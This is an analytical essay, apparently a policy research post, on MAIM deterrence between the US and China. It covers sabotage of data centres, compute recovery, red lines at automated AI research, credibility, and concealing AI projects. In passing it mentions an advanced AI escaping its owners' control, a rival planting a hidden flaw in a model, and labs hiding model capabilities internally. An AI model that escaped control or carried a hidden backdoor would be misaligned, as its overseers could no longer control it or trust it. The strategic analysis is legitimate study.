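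If China attacked Taiwan's chip factories, American developers would lose their main source of new chips. China would also damage its own AI programme, because it relies on legal and smuggled imports of Nvidia chips, which Taiwan's TSMC makes. But it would still have its domestic factories, unless the United States destroyed those in return.

### Giving the remaining chips to one laboratory

A government that loses most of its compute can decide who gets the rest. In the strike model, the government gives the leading AI company 90% of the surviving chips and 90% of all later ones. The company then stops serving customers, who had been using 37% of its frontier compute, and devotes all its compute to research.

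Suppose the leading company had 20% of the country's compute before the attack and used 63% of that for research, which is 12.6% of the national total. The attack destroys 90% of the country's chips, and the company's research receives nine-tenths of what is left, or 9% of the old total. The project that the attacker wanted to stop has then lost only 29% of its compute, even though the country has lost 90%.

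In the strike model, concentrating the surviving chips in the leading laboratory nearly cancels the effect of a medium attack. If the attacker hits only the factories, all the installed chips survive, and concentrating them raises the laboratory's research compute from 12.6% of the national total to 90%, about a sevenfold increase. Such an attack can therefore leave the laboratory better off. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan, for instance, could frighten Washington into creating the kind of project that Beijing feared.

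Reassigning chips to the leading company offsets less of the loss if that company already had a large share of them. If it had half of the country's compute before the attack, its research compute would fall from 31.5% of the country's pre-attack total to 9%, a loss of 71%. A government that had already given nearly all its chips to one laboratory would have almost nothing left to reassign, and a country racing as hard as it can might have done this before anybody attacked.

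The seized chips would also be less useful than the same number in one place. They would be of different types and in buildings spread across the country, so connecting them for a single training run would take time. Running many small experiments would be less affected. Businesses and public services that depended on AI would lose it, and the government would have to explain why it was making the damage worse. The model's 90% transfer in the month of the attack is therefore close to a best case for the defender.

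### Who would pay for the new data centres?

All of this assumes that construction continues on schedule. The strike model's results apply to a country that has chosen to keep racing despite sabotage and will spend whatever that takes. Private investors and insurers may not be so determined. After Iran's strikes, Amazon left its damaged Gulf sites out of service for more than half a year while the threat continued.

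Slower construction would matter more than the original damage. If frightened investors halved every planned addition, the country that lost 90% of its compute, again with a 12-month doubling time, would need 18 months to regain its old stock instead of 11. After three years it would be 14 months behind schedule, compared with two months if construction had gone on as planned. An attacker might cause some of the same fear among investors by destroying much less.

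PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026), a note for investors, warns that trillions of dollars of data-centre investment face growing security risks. This shows that the financial industry has noticed the danger, but investors may respond by demanding higher returns or building in safer places. A strike in Ohio would also give them much more reason to worry than one in Bahrain.

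Concentrating the surviving chips would make new data centres harder to finance. AI companies pay for them partly by selling access to their models, and a laboratory that cut off its customers would lose that income. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even minor frictions in deploying models would slow revenue growth and further scaling. Taking away nearly all of the customers' compute would be a much larger disruption, so the state would have to cover most of the cost of building.

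A state that believed it was in a race for survival would probably pay to rebuild its computing power. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that calls to treat data centres as strategic assets grew louder after the attacks in the Gulf. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes continuity of compute as a national security priority because interruptions could endanger vital national functions. These think-tank arguments don't commit anyone to spending, but an attack on home soil would make them much more persuasive. Even then, money would not produce new chips if the factories that make them had been destroyed.

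### Could better algorithms replace the lost chips?

Algorithms survive an attack on chips if the people and files survive too. How much this helps depends on how fast the algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from about threefold to sixtyfold a year, with Cunningham and colleagues' tripling at the bottom of the range.

A country that loses 90% of its chips needs algorithms ten times as efficient to restore its effective compute. If efficiency triples every year, that takes about 25 months without replacement chips. If it rises sixtyfold a year, that takes less than seven months. Estimates may differ partly because they measure different things, since it is usually easier to reproduce an existing capability with less compute than to reach a new one. A laboratory at the frontier should therefore be cautious about relying on the highest figures, although a follower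 copying known methods might do better.

These calculations also assume that the laboratory's research continues at full speed after it loses chips. Cunningham and colleagues list several reasons to doubt this. Work by Whitfill and Wu suggests that finding better algorithms may take more and more compute for experiments, and work by Gundlach and others suggests that some improvements may depend on larger training runs. If so, a laboratory reduced to a tenth of its chips would find new methods more slowly and gain less from them.

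Cunningham and colleagues also quote Beren Millidge's claim that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", meaning that better training data explains most of the gains. If this is right, more of a laboratory's past progress would survive an attack, because it can keep copies of its data in several places. It would still need chips to generate new data with AI models.

The strike model's limit on the delay from a late strike depends on AI research accelerating itself. When AI systems are improving algorithms very quickly, a laboratory with few chips can make up for the missing hardware sooner. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, this feedback is not yet self-sustaining. If it never becomes so, destroying compute would cause a longer delay than the model predicts. The rival would also have less to fear, since the leader would be less likely to pull away.

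Forecasters don't consider much faster growth likely in the next few years. In a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would accelerate threefold by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave it 8%. If growth did triple in speed, a laboratory could make up the same loss of effective compute in a third of the time.

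A late attack may also cause less delay if the rival has already automated AI research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that once an AI can do this research, a state may need very little time to break out of an agreement, even with limited compute. It might then be necessary to delete the capable systems and go back to weaker ones, which would be hard to verify. Destroying data centres at that stage may reduce the number of copies of the automated researcher the rival can run, but a rival that kept the weights elsewhere doesn't have to invent it again.

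### When would a short delay be enough?

A delay lowers the leader's chance of dominance only if something happens during the delay that stops the leader from eventually winning. If the rival does nothing useful with the extra time, the leader still achieves dominance a year or two later.

A delay might let the attacker catch up. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* discusses a case in which America is on course to reach superintelligence three months before China, and China has to decide whether to accept defeat or do something drastic, such as bombing American data centres. If a three-month lead would decide the winner, a six-month delay would be enough to change the outcome. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14. Epoch AI puts the average gap at seven months, in which case China would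 need a longer delay.

But catching up with today's models would not give China as many chips as the United States. Suppose the United States has 75% of the world's compute and China has 9%, and both stocks double every 12 months. China then destroys 90% of American compute and loses none of its own. This puts China slightly ahead, with 9% of the original world total to America's 7.5%. If both countries keep building as planned, the United States overtakes China again in about 12 days. China would therefore have to stop American construction as well, or already be so close to superintelligence that the number of chips hardly mattered.

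The United States already has more compute, so if it attacked China, it would have no catching up to do and any delay would lengthen its lead. The same kind of attack is therefore worth more to the country that is ahead, but MAIM depends on the country that is behind having a convincing threat.

Asia Society argues that the AI race has no finish line because rivals could copy advanced AI, and it points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. If this is right, delaying a rival by a few months would make little difference.

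States could also use the time to negotiate. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a companion piece to *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggests that states could use their ability to sabotage each other's projects to demand transparency. An AI might inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complies with the agreement. The delay would only have to last until the two sides have an agreement they can check. A nuclear power with no AI industry might also threaten both frontrunners to allow time for a settlement before either of them won.

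Threatening an attack is probably a better way to secure monitoring than carrying one out. According to the strike model paper, a country forced to accept monitoring after an attack would have a strong incentive to cheat. It would also have learned to spread out its chips, harden its buildings and put its AI projects under military control. The time gained would be worth less to people who wanted it for safety research, because the rival's project would now be more secretive and more focused on weapons.

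An agreement would also have to work faster as compute grew. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pact between a leader and a follower. It defines the window for responding as the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time needed to put a response into effect. If catching up takes 12 months and the response takes eight, for example, the window is four months. If growth in compute cuts the catch-up time to eight months, there is no window left. A delay of two or three years would therefore be long enough to negotiate an agreement, but the agreement might need constant tightening afterwards.

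The rival could also plan repeated attacks to keep a country's compute at or below its level before the first one. Suppose it destroys 90% each time the stock returns to that level. With a 12-month doubling time and construction continuing on schedule, the second attack comes after 11 months, the third less than seven months later, and the fourth less than five months after that. The intervals shrink because the country is adding chips faster all the time. In practice, the country might stop building in exposed places long before the fourth attack, which would slow its project but also leave fewer good targets.

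MIRI notes that an attacker may have to try the milder steps on the escalation ladder before it knows whether harsher ones are necessary. The harshest steps also move the threat from denial towards punishment. A government that could tolerate a year's delay might still refuse to risk several rounds of bombing and what could follow, in which case it would be deterred mainly by the prospect of war.

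## Would the threat of attack be believed?

For a government that could live with a year's delay, the main deterrent is the war that might follow an attack on its data centres, so it has to judge whether its rival would risk that war. Such a threat depends on four things. The threatened government has to recognise the red line, the limit whose crossing brings a response. It has to believe that its rival has the means to attack, and also the will to do so even though the victim may retaliate. It also needs some assurance that holding back will keep it safe, because if it expects to be attacked anyway, the threat gives it no reason to hold back.

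Abecassis of MIRI tests MAIM against a longer checklist, drawing on earlier work by Michael Mazarr of RAND. Three of his seven conditions concern the red line: the threatened state cannot get what it wants without crossing it, outsiders can monitor it, and the threatening state can explain where it is. Two more are that the threatening state has the means and the will to carry out its threat. The last two are that the threatened harm outweighs the possible gain, and that the threatened state responds to costs and benefits at all. American policy on Taiwan meets the red-line conditions fairly well, because nobody could overlook a full-scale invasion, even though Washington is deliberately vague about whether it would fight. Abecassis thinks MAIM's main defect is the lack of an equally clear line.

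### A line that a laboratory can cross by degrees

When critics said that MAIM had no red lines, Hendrycks and Khoja offered the intelligence recursion as one. Hendrycks describes it as "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". They agreed that a threat to attack when a rival reaches "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, would be useless, because the term is too vague for anyone to know what to avoid.

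However, laboratories automate their research gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, call this a "salami slicing problem". No single step is large enough to justify a war, but together the steps complete the automation. The United States could keep adding chips and enlarging its training runs without ever giving China an obvious moment to object.

A laboratory could speed up its research a great deal without fully automating it, and so without crossing Hendrycks's line. Suppose AI systems do 90% of the research in almost no time, and people do the other 10% at their usual speed. Research then runs about ten times as fast. At 95%, it runs about 20 times as fast, though a real laboratory might run short of chips before it got that far. Moving the line to 90% wouldn't help much, because a foreign spy would struggle to tell 85% from 90%, and even the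 laboratory's own managers might not know which it was.

Abecassis also finds problems with drawing the line earlier, at models that would make automated research possible. Developers improve their models broadly, so one that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, and a ban would catch a lot of ordinary commercial work. Developers also cannot predict how good their next model will be, even at something as narrow as finding software flaws. And a model could pass an inspection but cross the line some months later, because developers can make a finished model more capable with further training, or with software that lets it use tools and work through longer tasks.

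He would rather have states base the limit on physical things, such as factories for advanced chips or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can see much more easily. But under that limit, states would have to stop advanced AI development altogether and give up some of its benefits, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors hope to let most development continue.

I think the greater difficulty with a red line at large data centres is that the United States has already built dozens of them. China would have to demand that Washington close sites it is using, and governments are much less willing to give up something they have than something they have only planned. A fixed limit on compute would also loosen over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a developer could have nine times as much effective compute after two years without exceeding the limit.

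Hendrycks and Khoja accept that automated research may be too close to superintelligence to be a good red line. In that case, they say, inspections could support earlier lines with wider safety margins. Abecassis had already objected that this is circular, because a state needs a believable threat to win inspections but needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He describes a way out, which is to threaten harmless AI projects, or things unrelated to AI, until the rival lets inspectors in. He says that states would have reason to resist this as blackmail, and that it seems to have no precedent.

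Hendrycks and Khoja's milder answer is to start with ordinary spying and add inspections later. This breaks the circle if spying works well enough at the start. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* both cast doubt on whether a state could follow a rival's progress that reliably.

### How much can ambiguity do?

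A second defence is that deterrence can work without a precise red line. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be. So far, nobody has brought down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that vague legal terms such as "reasonable" still restrain people. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get a jet shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would.

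These examples show that a vague threat can restrain somebody, but they are weaker support for MAIM than they look. A rival has little to gain from blacking out America in peacetime, so the intact grid is weak evidence that the threat works, while MAIM has to deter rivals from pursuing the largest prize imaginable. Everyone would also know that a blackout had happened, even if they disagreed about whether it was bad enough to justify a nuclear response. An AI system that takes over a little more of a laboratory's research produces no such obvious event. Ambiguity seems to limit how far the Russian jets go without stopping the incursions, which is the salami problem again.

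Suppose nobody knows how far the United States can go before China attacks, and each American step forward carries a 5% chance of provoking an attack. A president may well accept that risk for one step, but over ten steps the chance of an attack is about 40%. That might deter a government planning all ten, but in the United States private companies take most of the steps, and none of them is responsible for the total risk. An ambiguous threshold is therefore better at deterring a planned bid for dominance than at stopping gradual progress, which is closer to how AI has developed so far.

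Hendrycks and Khoja say that if all other communication fails, the first small act of sabotage will show the rival that it has gone too far. Delaney thinks this would be more convincing than words, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

For sabotage to send a message, however, the victim has to know who carried it out. Hendrycks and Khoja also maintain that MAIM works even when the victim cannot identify the attacker. Each claim is reasonable alone, but a single attack can't easily be both anonymous and a clear message. An anonymous power failure makes racing more expensive, but Washington can't tell from it whose limit it has reached or what would satisfy the attacker. If Beijing takes responsibility, Washington understands the message but also knows whom to retaliate against. A private admission through diplomats might be the best compromise, since it would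 let both governments avoid a public confrontation.

### Seven differences from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make mutual assured destruction work and ask whether MAIM shares them. They took some of the points from an early RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025).

| What makes MAD work | Does MAIM have it? |
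|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line | No. AI development has no equivalent of a launch |
| The victim can see the attack coming | No. States may hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge what an AI can do |
| The victim knows who attacked | No. AI could imitate another country's methods |
| The victim's ability to retaliate survives | Unclear. Nobody knows what an attack using advanced AI would look like |
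| Retaliation gets through | Unclear. Developers can rebuild data centres or move their training elsewhere |
| The weapons stay under their owners' control | Unclear. An advanced AI might escape |
| Both sides understand all this | No, or at least not yet |

Not all of these differences count against MAIM. The third and fourth concern what happens after somebody has used AI as a weapon, but MAIM is supposed to work earlier, while the AI is still in development. At that stage a state usually knows whose data centre it is looking at, and nobody has yet destroyed its ability to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that their critics are judging MAIM by the standards of retaliation. The risk that an AI escapes makes building it more dangerous, but that risk also gives other countries, including the builder's allies, a stronger reason to stop the project.

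That leaves the red line, visibility, the chance that an attack succeeds, and mutual understanding. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAD has also worked under imperfect conditions. This is true, but a 10% chance of losing every major city would deter almost any government, while the same chance of losing its data centres would not. MAIM's threat therefore has to be more certain than MAD's, but it is less certain on all four points.

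Governments might come to understand each other's threats better with time. Wildeford and Delaney observe that training an AI is a normal commercial activity, whereas firing missiles at a data centre is unthinkable in peacetime. MAIM depends on governments coming to see some training runs as acts of war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic realities, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments accepted MAD after seeing what nuclear weapons did to two cities. An AI race may not produce such clear evidence of the danger before one side wins.

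### Are the means good enough?

RAND researchers deny that either side could carry out the larger threat. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their argument that, without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. They also point out that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks could then prevent the attack. The threat therefore works only until one state reaches superintelligence, which gives the leader a strong reason to get there quickly.

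Hitting a few dozen sites might halve American AI compute, but that would only delay a country that kept building. To stop the project permanently, an attacker would have to hit many more sites and attack repeatedly.

MIRI offers a little evidence from tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in an imagined AI race. Abecassis reports that the American and Chinese players commonly sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but he had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. He admits the sample is limited. The people who write and run such games also decide how well each attack works, so the results partly reflect their assumptions. The games are better evidence that players in these roles will try sabotage than that sabotage would fail to stop AI development.

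There may be an easier way to deny the leader decisive dominance. Delaney suggests that China could put a hidden flaw in an American model, or simply claim to have done so. If American commanders could not rule out a flaw, they might hesitate to trust the model with anything important. A president already nervous about relying on an AI to locate every Chinese missile would have another reason not to. This might stop a country from using a superintelligence to disarm a rival, which is MAIM's main concern, though it would not stop the country from building one. A bluff would fail if American engineers could show that the model had no hidden flaw, and I expect they would put enormous effort into doing so.

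### Deterring the attacker

Attacking a nuclear power's data centres is dangerous, and the victim can try to deter the attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the biggest problem with MAIM's credibility. They cite America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

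Their choice can be written as a crude inequality. Let p be the chance that the leader will come to dominate if nobody interferes, and q the chance that an attack would prevent this. L is the harm of being dominated. Let r be the chance that the attack starts a major war, and R the harm of that war. The attack is worth making only if

p × q × L > r × R

If p is 50%, q is 40%, and the attacker considers domination and war equally bad, it should attack only if the risk of war is below 20%. If it considers domination twice as bad as war, it can accept a risk of up to 40%. If the attack would only delay the leader, and nothing useful would happen during the delay, q is close to zero and almost any risk of war is too high.

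Wildeford and Delaney describe a counter-strategy for the United States that would change the variables in this inequality. The United States would promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, which raises r, and harden the projects, which lowers q. It would also hide their progress, so that China could not judge when or where to strike. Hiding could backfire, though, because a frightened government that can't see what its rival is doing may assume the worst and raise its estimate of p. Wildeford and Delaney call the strategy risky, but say that it keeps a decisive American victory possible and isn't obviously more dangerous than MAIM without good communication.

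A threat of massive retaliation also has a credibility problem. A nuclear strike on China would not restore a destroyed data centre, and it would put American cities in danger, so a president who threatened one might not be believed. But the threat doesn't need to be fully believed. In the example above, a one-in-five chance of war is enough to make the attack not worth the risk. The attacker has the harder task, because it has to convince the leader that sabotage would almost certainly succeed.

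The promise would also work much better against missiles than against hackers. China could begin with a small, deniable intrusion and follow it with slightly larger ones, none bad enough to justify a war. Small acts of sabotage carry little risk of war, so a threat to commit them is easy to believe, but they are also the least likely to stop a project. A rival's threat to harass the leader for years is therefore much more believable than a threat to stop it. MAIM needs an attack that is damaging enough to stop the project but mild enough to avoid a war, and the best candidate, a cyberattack that does lasting physical damage, is difficult to carry out.

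A government might still order a larger attack if it feared for its survival, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, advises the United States to consider preventive strikes on Chinese data centres if China makes a surprise breakthrough. A think tank does not bear the consequences of such advice, so the recommendation is better evidence of what analysts are willing to consider than of what a president would do.

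Mazarr doubts that the fear will become so acute. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to be much stronger in some fields than in others. He also expects that discoveries will still need testing and that products will still have to be manufactured. If he is right, a leader will never suddenly have to choose between attacking and submitting, and p will stay low enough to make waiting attractive. His argument depends heavily on gradual progress, and he concedes that a single clear threshold could change governments' calculations.

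RAND's critique of MAIM argues that the threat of attack isn't credible, and also that it would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side scrutinising the other almost to the point of paranoia. Both objections can be true, even though they seem to conflict, because the two sides may see the threat differently. Washington might dismiss Beijing's warnings as bluff and carry on, while Beijing, which meant them, prepares to attack. That would be about the worst case for both countries.

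Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could cause a war, but they argue that the race for superintelligence creates these dangers and would do so even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They also reject the RAND paper's description of sabotage threats as "unilateral and coercive". In their view, the state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor, and a state that threatens to stop it is defending itself. If the threatening state's people and allies agree, its threat could be more credible, since a government finds it easier to carry out a threat they consider justified. But the leading state will probably believe that it is building AI for medicine, growth and its own defence. It may therefore see an attack as unprovoked and feel obliged to retaliate, even if a neutral judge would consider the attack justified.

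### Would restraint be rewarded?

The fourth requirement, assurance, gets less attention in this debate, but a threat can fail without it even when everybody believes the threat. If the United States slowed down, it would want to know that China would stop attacking its data centres and would not use the time to overtake it. Delaney thinks China would probably agree to limit its own AI development, because a government worried enough about superintelligence to risk war would presumably accept limits in return for American ones. That is plausible if China fears any superintelligence, including its own, but it has less reason to accept limits if it mainly fears American superintelligence.

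In Abecassis's tabletop exercises, both sides kept sabotaging each other and kept building. If real governments did the same, assurance would fail, because a state that expects sabotage whatever it does has no incentive to hold back and may as well race harder to make up for the losses. Ambiguous red lines cause a similar problem. A government that doesn't know where the line is also doesn't know how much restraint would keep it safe. Ambiguity may make it more cautious, but it could also make restraint look pointless.

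China would need assurance as well. The country leading in AI could try to remove the motive for an attack by promising never to use its AI to crush anyone. Delaney doubts that any promise made before a state achieved dominance could bind it afterwards, when nobody would be strong enough to enforce the promise. As a partial remedy, he suggests that the United States build its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create a model without this restriction. This would constrain the United States in a way that a treaty could not, though Washington may not want the constraint, and Beijing would need a way to check it.

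He also distinguishes a decisive advantage from one so great that its holder could use it and lose almost nothing. A dominant America might leave China alone because a confrontation would interrupt America's economic boom, or because a few Chinese warheads might survive. This is unlikely to reassure Chinese leaders much, because their survival would depend on how much America expected to lose, which could change.

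Two later proposals from RAND try to provide assurance without threatening anyone's AI projects. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI development. He would back this with better intelligence, continued investment, and dispersed or hardened infrastructure that could survive an attack if the promise failed. He argues that MAIM reverses the Cold War logic of MAD, which kept the peace by making a first strike hopeless, because MAIM depends on the threat to strike first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt, and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying either to win the race or to slow it down.

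Both proposals would make war over a data centre less likely, but neither would stop a state that could achieve dominance. Mazarr admits that promises alone wouldn't be enough, because the two countries trust each other so little. Whether his plan is better than MAIM depends on how suddenly superintelligence might arrive. If progress is gradual and uneven, MAIM risks a war over a danger that may never appear. If it is sudden, a state that promised not to attack will have given up its best chance to avoid defeat, unless it breaks the promise.

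### Delaney's 25%

Delaney quantifies these doubts by estimating a 70% chance that China expects to be disempowered, a 60% chance that it then delays American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that all three happen. The premises don't have to be independent for this calculation to be valid, because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. But changing one number may require changing the others.

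| Case | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's estimate | 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| Every premise ten points lower | 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| Every premise ten points higher | 80% | 70% | 70% | 39% |
| America is less likely to back down | 70% | 60% | 40% | 17% |
| The same, and China is less willing to attack | 70% | 40% | 40% | 11% |
| China's attacks do enough damage half as often | 70% | 30% | 60% | 13% |

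Moderate disagreements about the inputs can therefore move the answer from about one in nine to two in five. The fifth row shows the likely effect of a believable American promise to retaliate, since Delaney notes that China will be less inclined to attack if it expects a strong response. But if China attacks only when it has good reason to think that America will give way, the attacks that happen will be the ones most likely to succeed, so the third probability should be higher.

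Delaney supports the first premise mainly because he expects China's spies to follow American progress closely, and its understanding of AI to improve as the effects become obvious. But he also says that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China could see what American laboratories are doing and still misjudge where it leads. I don't have a strong reason to change his 70% estimate, although it is a forecast of what a secretive government will believe about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

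Delaney's 60% for the second premise looks too high to me. The premise requires China to be both willing to attack and able to cause a six-month delay. If China were 80% likely to attack, its attacks would have to cause that delay 75% of the time for the combined probability to reach 60%. Even destroying 90% of American compute a year before the milestone might only just cause such a delay. Cyberattacks would have to do unusually lasting damage to cause one that long, and China has most reason to fear making the more violent attacks.

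On the third premise, Delaney expects Americans to care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world. Politicians might find it humiliating to give in to Chinese threats, but they could do so without admitting it, by saying they were slowing down because of their own worries about safety. This seems a real advantage. However, an attack on American soil would probably make the public angrier and less willing to compromise, at least at first.

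Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months, but under his premises that chance is 42% (70% × 60%), because the second premise already includes the delay. The 25% also depends on the third premise, that the United States gives up trying to develop superintelligence alone. His numbers therefore imply a 25% chance that China delays the United States and the United States backs down, a 17% chance that the United States is delayed but keeps racing, and a 58% chance that China either doesn't expect disempowerment or doesn't cause a six-month delay.

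For someone who wants more time for safety research, the relevant figure is the 42%, though in the 17% of cases where America races on, the extra months would come during a violent confrontation between nuclear powers. The 25% is the better starting point for judging whether MAIM prevents American dominance.

Neither figure includes deterrence in the strict sense, in which Washington foresees an attack and never makes its bid. Suppose there is a 20% chance of this whenever China expects to be disempowered, and his other numbers apply the rest of the time. The chance that the United States holds back would rise from 25% to 34%, and the chance of an attack that causes a six-month delay would fall from 42% to 34%, still as high as the chance of American restraint.

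## Could a decisive AI project be hidden?

Foreign governments can threaten only the projects they know about, so a state bidding for dominance might try to do it in secret. It could hide the site by putting chips at an undisclosed location. It could hide what it does at a known site, for instance by training a dangerous model in a data centre that supposedly just serves customers. Or it could hide how capable a finished model is by keeping the model inside the laboratory.

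Satellites are good at finding large sites, but they show very little about what the chips are doing and nothing about how capable a model is. America's giant data centres are already on public maps, so a secret American project would probably hide what goes on inside them. China has less compute and fewer known large sites, and would gain more from having chips that other countries don't know about.

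### What shows from above

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that inspectors would start with compute because large-scale AI development needs physical equipment that somebody has to house, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how small a data centre must be to blend in with ordinary buildings.

| H100 equivalents | Power | What an observer sees |
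|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for reliably detecting a data centre at about 10 MW. A program that recognises data centres in satellite pictures found every one above that size in its test sample and missed the four smaller ones. They admit that the threshold rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The threshold also assumes that nobody has tried to disguise the building.

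A limit measured in megawatts allows more computing power each year as chips become more efficient. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100 equivalents today could hold about 41,000 in three years.

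### Known sites, unknown work

An intelligence agency may know a data centre's address, its power supply and roughly how many chips it holds without knowing whether those chips are serving customers, training a new model or running automated researchers. This is a problem for MAIM because the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose is fully automated AI research, which a laboratory could start by changing how it uses its chips, without constructing a new building.

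Electricity use gives only weak clues to a hidden AI project. Training draws power steadily day and night, but so do some commercial services. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates Chinese compute from the demand for it, notes that use of the recommendation systems behind apps such as Douyin and Taobao drops little overnight. It allows 45,000 H100 equivalents for government surveillance, industrial systems and military-related AI combined, but this is its least certain estimate because military AI use "leaves essentially no public trace".

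Official totals don't help much either. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares the 1,882 exaflops of AI computing power that China's industry ministry reported in April with the far smaller total in a public ranking of supercomputers. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The newspaper concedes the two figures aren't directly comparable, and the gap may be due more to counting methods than to secret machines. The ministry's total would equal about 1.9 million H100 chips if each did about one petaflop (a thousandth of an exaflop), as an H100 does at one common level of precision. At the four petaflops per chip that some analysts use, it would equal about 470,000.

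### Arnold's objection

Arnold, a guest commentator for AI Frontiers, argued in August 2025 that MAIM has an "observability problem". A state watching its rival can miss a dangerous project, for example if American spies fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory has found a much better way to build models. It can also mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. In Arnold's hypothetical example, Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that China is surging ahead, and sabotages what was meant to be a national cloud-computing service.

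Arnold gives several reasons to expect such mistakes. Chips and data centres are an unreliable measure of progress, because a new algorithm can matter just as much. A breakthrough may also come too quickly for spies to report in time. There are many laboratories to watch, some with several sites, and the Chinese ones are probably harder to infiltrate than the American ones. Spying is also provocative, because an agent who can check a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too. A state that expects spies may also feed them false information.

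Hendrycks and his co-authors had already accepted part of this. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states develop ways to tell destabilising projects from acceptable ones. They expect AI-assisted inspection to help in the distant future, when development needs fewer or less centralised chips. Arnold replies that these tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late to help.

Some of Arnold's other reasons are weaker. The main example of a missed advance is R1, the efficient model that surprised senior American officials when DeepSeek released it in January 2025. But DeepSeek wasn't a secret project, so their surprise is better evidence that they weren't paying attention than that nobody could have known. Arnold also cites the number of laboratories, but the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears of losing track of compute are overstated, since few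 companies own the data centres (*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*). Arnold's point about the speed of a breakthrough is harder to answer, because better spying helps only if someone can understand the report and act on it before the rival has finished.

Even good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms when the threat is rare. Suppose the world has 500 large data centres and one is being used for a bid for dominance. An agency that judges each site correctly 95% of the time will probably flag the dangerous one, but it will also flag about 25 harmless ones, so fewer than 4% of the flagged sites will be real threats. The agency would look more closely before anyone attacked, but that takes time, and a frightened government may not want to wait.

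### Models that stay inside the laboratory

A finished model is even harder to assess from outside, but keeping it private gives rivals another reason to break in. In testimony to a US commission on China, Lohn (2026) gave the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which outsiders could not try, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. Lohn added that the companies hold a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which makes them still more attractive to thieves.

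The faster a laboratory is progressing, the more progress it can hide by delaying a release. If automated research had sped up its work tenfold, four months of secrecy would hide ten times as much progress.

Companies have reasons not to keep such secrets for long. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that they continually need to raise money, which is much easier with something impressive to show. More employees would know about a larger breakthrough, and any of them might leak it. Foreign spies would probably find out anyway. These are good reasons for a company that depends on customers and investors, but a government-funded laboratory could stop selling its best models.

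*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that companies tell their own government about the AI systems they use internally, in return for energy and better security. This would stop a company from surprising its own government, but it would not reassure foreign governments, and the better security would make it harder for their spies to learn about the systems.

### Burying, sinking or disguising the chips

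A state that wants a secret data centre has to hide its electricity supply, its heat and its construction. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100 chips need about 150 MW, including their servers and network equipment. A developer could put the chips at a site that already uses a lot of power. Barath Harithas of CSIS, a Washington think tank, suggests in *Securing the AGI Laurel* that China might use aluminium smelters, or industrial parks near large dams such as the Three Gorges.

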